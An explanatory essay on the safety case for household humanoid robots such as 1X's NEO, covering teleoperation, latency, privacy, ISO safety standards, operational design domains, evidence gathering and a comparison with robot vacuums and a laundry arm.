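NEO is the best-known attempt to sell a general-purpose humanoid to families. It is soft-bodied, about 1.68 metres tall, and costs $20,000, or $499 a month for at least six months, according to Merritt (2025). It is advertised for chores such as unloading the dishwasher and watering plants. heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* reported that NEO's maker, 1X, planned its first deliveries to private customers by the end of the year. The company's California factory can make 10,000 robots in its first year, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots*.

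Much of NEO's work still depends on people. Computerra's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры* (2026), a Russian report from October, says an operator in a virtual-reality headset controls the robot. Owners can schedule times for a 1X employee to do chores that NEO can't yet do by itself. In August, the news site OODA Loop reported that 1X had not said which functions would be fully autonomous. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, says NEO's hands have touch sensing and force control, but that everyday chores will also require reliable autonomy.

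Promotional videos don't prove how much any of these robots can do alone. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked ten videos from robot makers in October. Three, all from Figure, were labelled as autonomous, and none of the ten indicated when a person was steering.

1X's operators control the robot's movements, which would be called remote driving in a car, and delay matters here too. If the radio link took 380 milliseconds in total, as Motional's does, and the operator took a second to react, a robot hand moving at half a metre per second would travel nearly 70 centimetres before it responded. It could therefore reach a child who had been well out of the way.

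An operator who watched all the time would also cost too much. NEO runs for four hours on a charge. If a family used one charge a day, the $499 monthly rent would come to about $4.20 an hour, which is well below the American minimum wage and also has to cover the robot itself. The scheduled sessions cost less, but they provide help with difficult tasks, not necessarily dangerous ones. Clearing a table may be easy enough for NEO to do alone, so no operator would be watching even with the toddler beside it.

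Supervision also lets a stranger see inside the home, which has raised doubts about privacy (Mielnik, 2026, *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*). The homes also supply training data, according to eWeek's *1X’s $20K Robot Targets US Homes in 2026*. Owners can blur people in the picture, close off rooms and require operators to get permission before connecting (Particle.news, *1X Opens Preorders for NEO, a Humanoid Home Robot*). These protections are sensible, but they remove information that a supervisor may need, such as whether a blurred child is reaching for a pan.

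### A standard for robots, without a standard home

The main international safety standard for household robots is ISO 13482. The 2014 edition covers personal care robots and excludes toys, medical devices and anything faster than 20 kilometres per hour. It deals mainly with harm to people, but also covers harm to pets and property where appropriate. It applies when people use the robot as intended or in ways the maker could reasonably foresee (ISO (2014)). Foreseeable use in a home with small children ought to include a lot of misuse.

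A new edition will cover service robots more broadly, in homes and businesses, and bases its requirements on the conditions in which people and robots touch. ISO registered the final draft for approval in July 2025, and ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* still listed it as in the approval phase in mid-2026. Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher in South Korea, objects that the draft covers risk assessment but sets no limits, test methods or means of enforcement, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026). The objection seems right for harm from misunderstanding. Engineers can measure how hard an arm pushes, but without an agreed test, each company can decide for itself whether its robot is good enough at recognizing hazards such as hot pans.

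Writing an operational design domain for a home is also difficult. Waymo maps streets before its cars drive on them, and the cars can stay within the mapped area. A household robot has to work in rooms that nobody has mapped, where the furniture moves and the dangerous objects change from hour to hour. Its users are also untrained. In a working draft of a related standard, ISO contrasts industrial robots, which work where employers restrict public access, with service robots, which people of any age or ability may use. BSI's consumer guide lists "incorrect robotic autonomous decisions and actions" among the hazards and recommends clear labels and a detailed manual, though neither will help a two-year-old.

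A company could still define the domain by task instead of by place. It might allow folding laundry and watering plants but exclude the stove, medicine and anything sharp. Azeem and colleagues suggest something similar for robots run by language models that nobody can show to be safe in general. The robot would then have to notice when it was about to leave this domain, such as when someone has left scissors in the laundry basket. It would also need a safe way to stop. Freezing in place is a poor minimal risk condition for a robot holding a hot pan at a toddler's height, and a humanoid also has to keep its balance when it stops.

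### Collecting evidence in homes

At an average of 25 miles per hour, Waymo's 271 million driverless miles would take about 11 million hours. No household humanoid has a record close to that. Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, estimates that customers installed about 20,000 humanoids of all kinds worldwide in 2025, but that only a few thousand are working (Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026)). Most of the others were for entertainment.

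If 10,000 robots each worked four hours a day, they would match Waymo's total hours in about nine months. But hours under remote control provide little evidence of how the robot behaves alone.

Recording the harm would be harder than it is for cars. A car can detect its own crash, and NHTSA's order requires crashes to be reported. Home robots have no such reporting system, and a robot may have left the kitchen by the time a child touches the pan, so its records would show a cleared table. *SafeCasa* (2026), a set of test data for household robots, scores safety and task success separately, so it can count this as an "unsafe success". A company would need to do the same in real homes, perhaps by asking families about injuries and near misses and having people review a sample of recordings, which brings back the problem of privacy.

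Researchers also lack a human benchmark, though they could start to build one. The American injury data used for ASIMOV come from about 100 hospital emergency departments and describe how each accident happened. They don't include how many hours people spent cooking or clearing tables without getting hurt. Time-use surveys might supply a rough figure for those hours, but researchers would also have to separate homes with small children from those without.

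### Which safety cases could someone write today?

Robot vacuum cleaners have worked alone in homes for years. A typical one might weigh 4 kilograms and move at 0.3 metres per second, so it would collide with about 0.2 joules of energy. NEO weighs 30 kilograms. If it toppled like a rigid rod, it would release about 250 joules, more than a thousand times as much, though its soft covering would absorb some of that. NEO is also strong enough to lift more than 68 kilograms, according to Robotics 24/7's *1X announces NEO consumer-ready humanoid robot pre-order details, with $200 deposit*.

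The vacuum cleaner is also safe because it can do so little. It never picks up a knife, and it accepts only a few commands. The table compares it with NEO and with a hypothetical machine in between, a weak arm that is fixed in place and only folds laundry. The entries are judgements about what a company could support with evidence now.

| Claim in the safety case | Vacuum cleaner | Laundry arm | Humanoid such as NEO |
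|---|---|---|---|
| Contact won't seriously injure anyone | Yes, from its weight and speed | Yes, if tests confirm that its motors are weak enough | Only in part, because of falls and grip strength |
| It can stop safely at any moment | Yes, unless it stops where someone may trip | Yes | Only if it can keep its balance and put down what it is holding |
| It won't put a dangerous object within reach | Yes, because it carries nothing | Probably, if it can detect anything that isn't cloth | No |
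| It refuses dangerous requests | Yes, because it accepts only a few commands | Yes, for the same reason | No |

The safety argument for the vacuum cleaner and the laundry arm barely depends on good decisions, so a company could make most of it from measurements of force, speed and stopping. The argument for a humanoid needs evidence of good judgement, and the results of the 2026 tests count against it. NEO's maker could rely less on the robot's judgement by limiting it to a few tasks with harmless objects, then adding others as the evidence came in. But NEO costs $20,000 because it is supposed to do everything, and at first it would do only those few tasks.

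The company could also require an adult to stay in the room. The parent would then have to supervise the robot as a driver supervises a Level 2 car, which people do badly. The robot would also be of little use if a parent had to stand and watch it clear the table.
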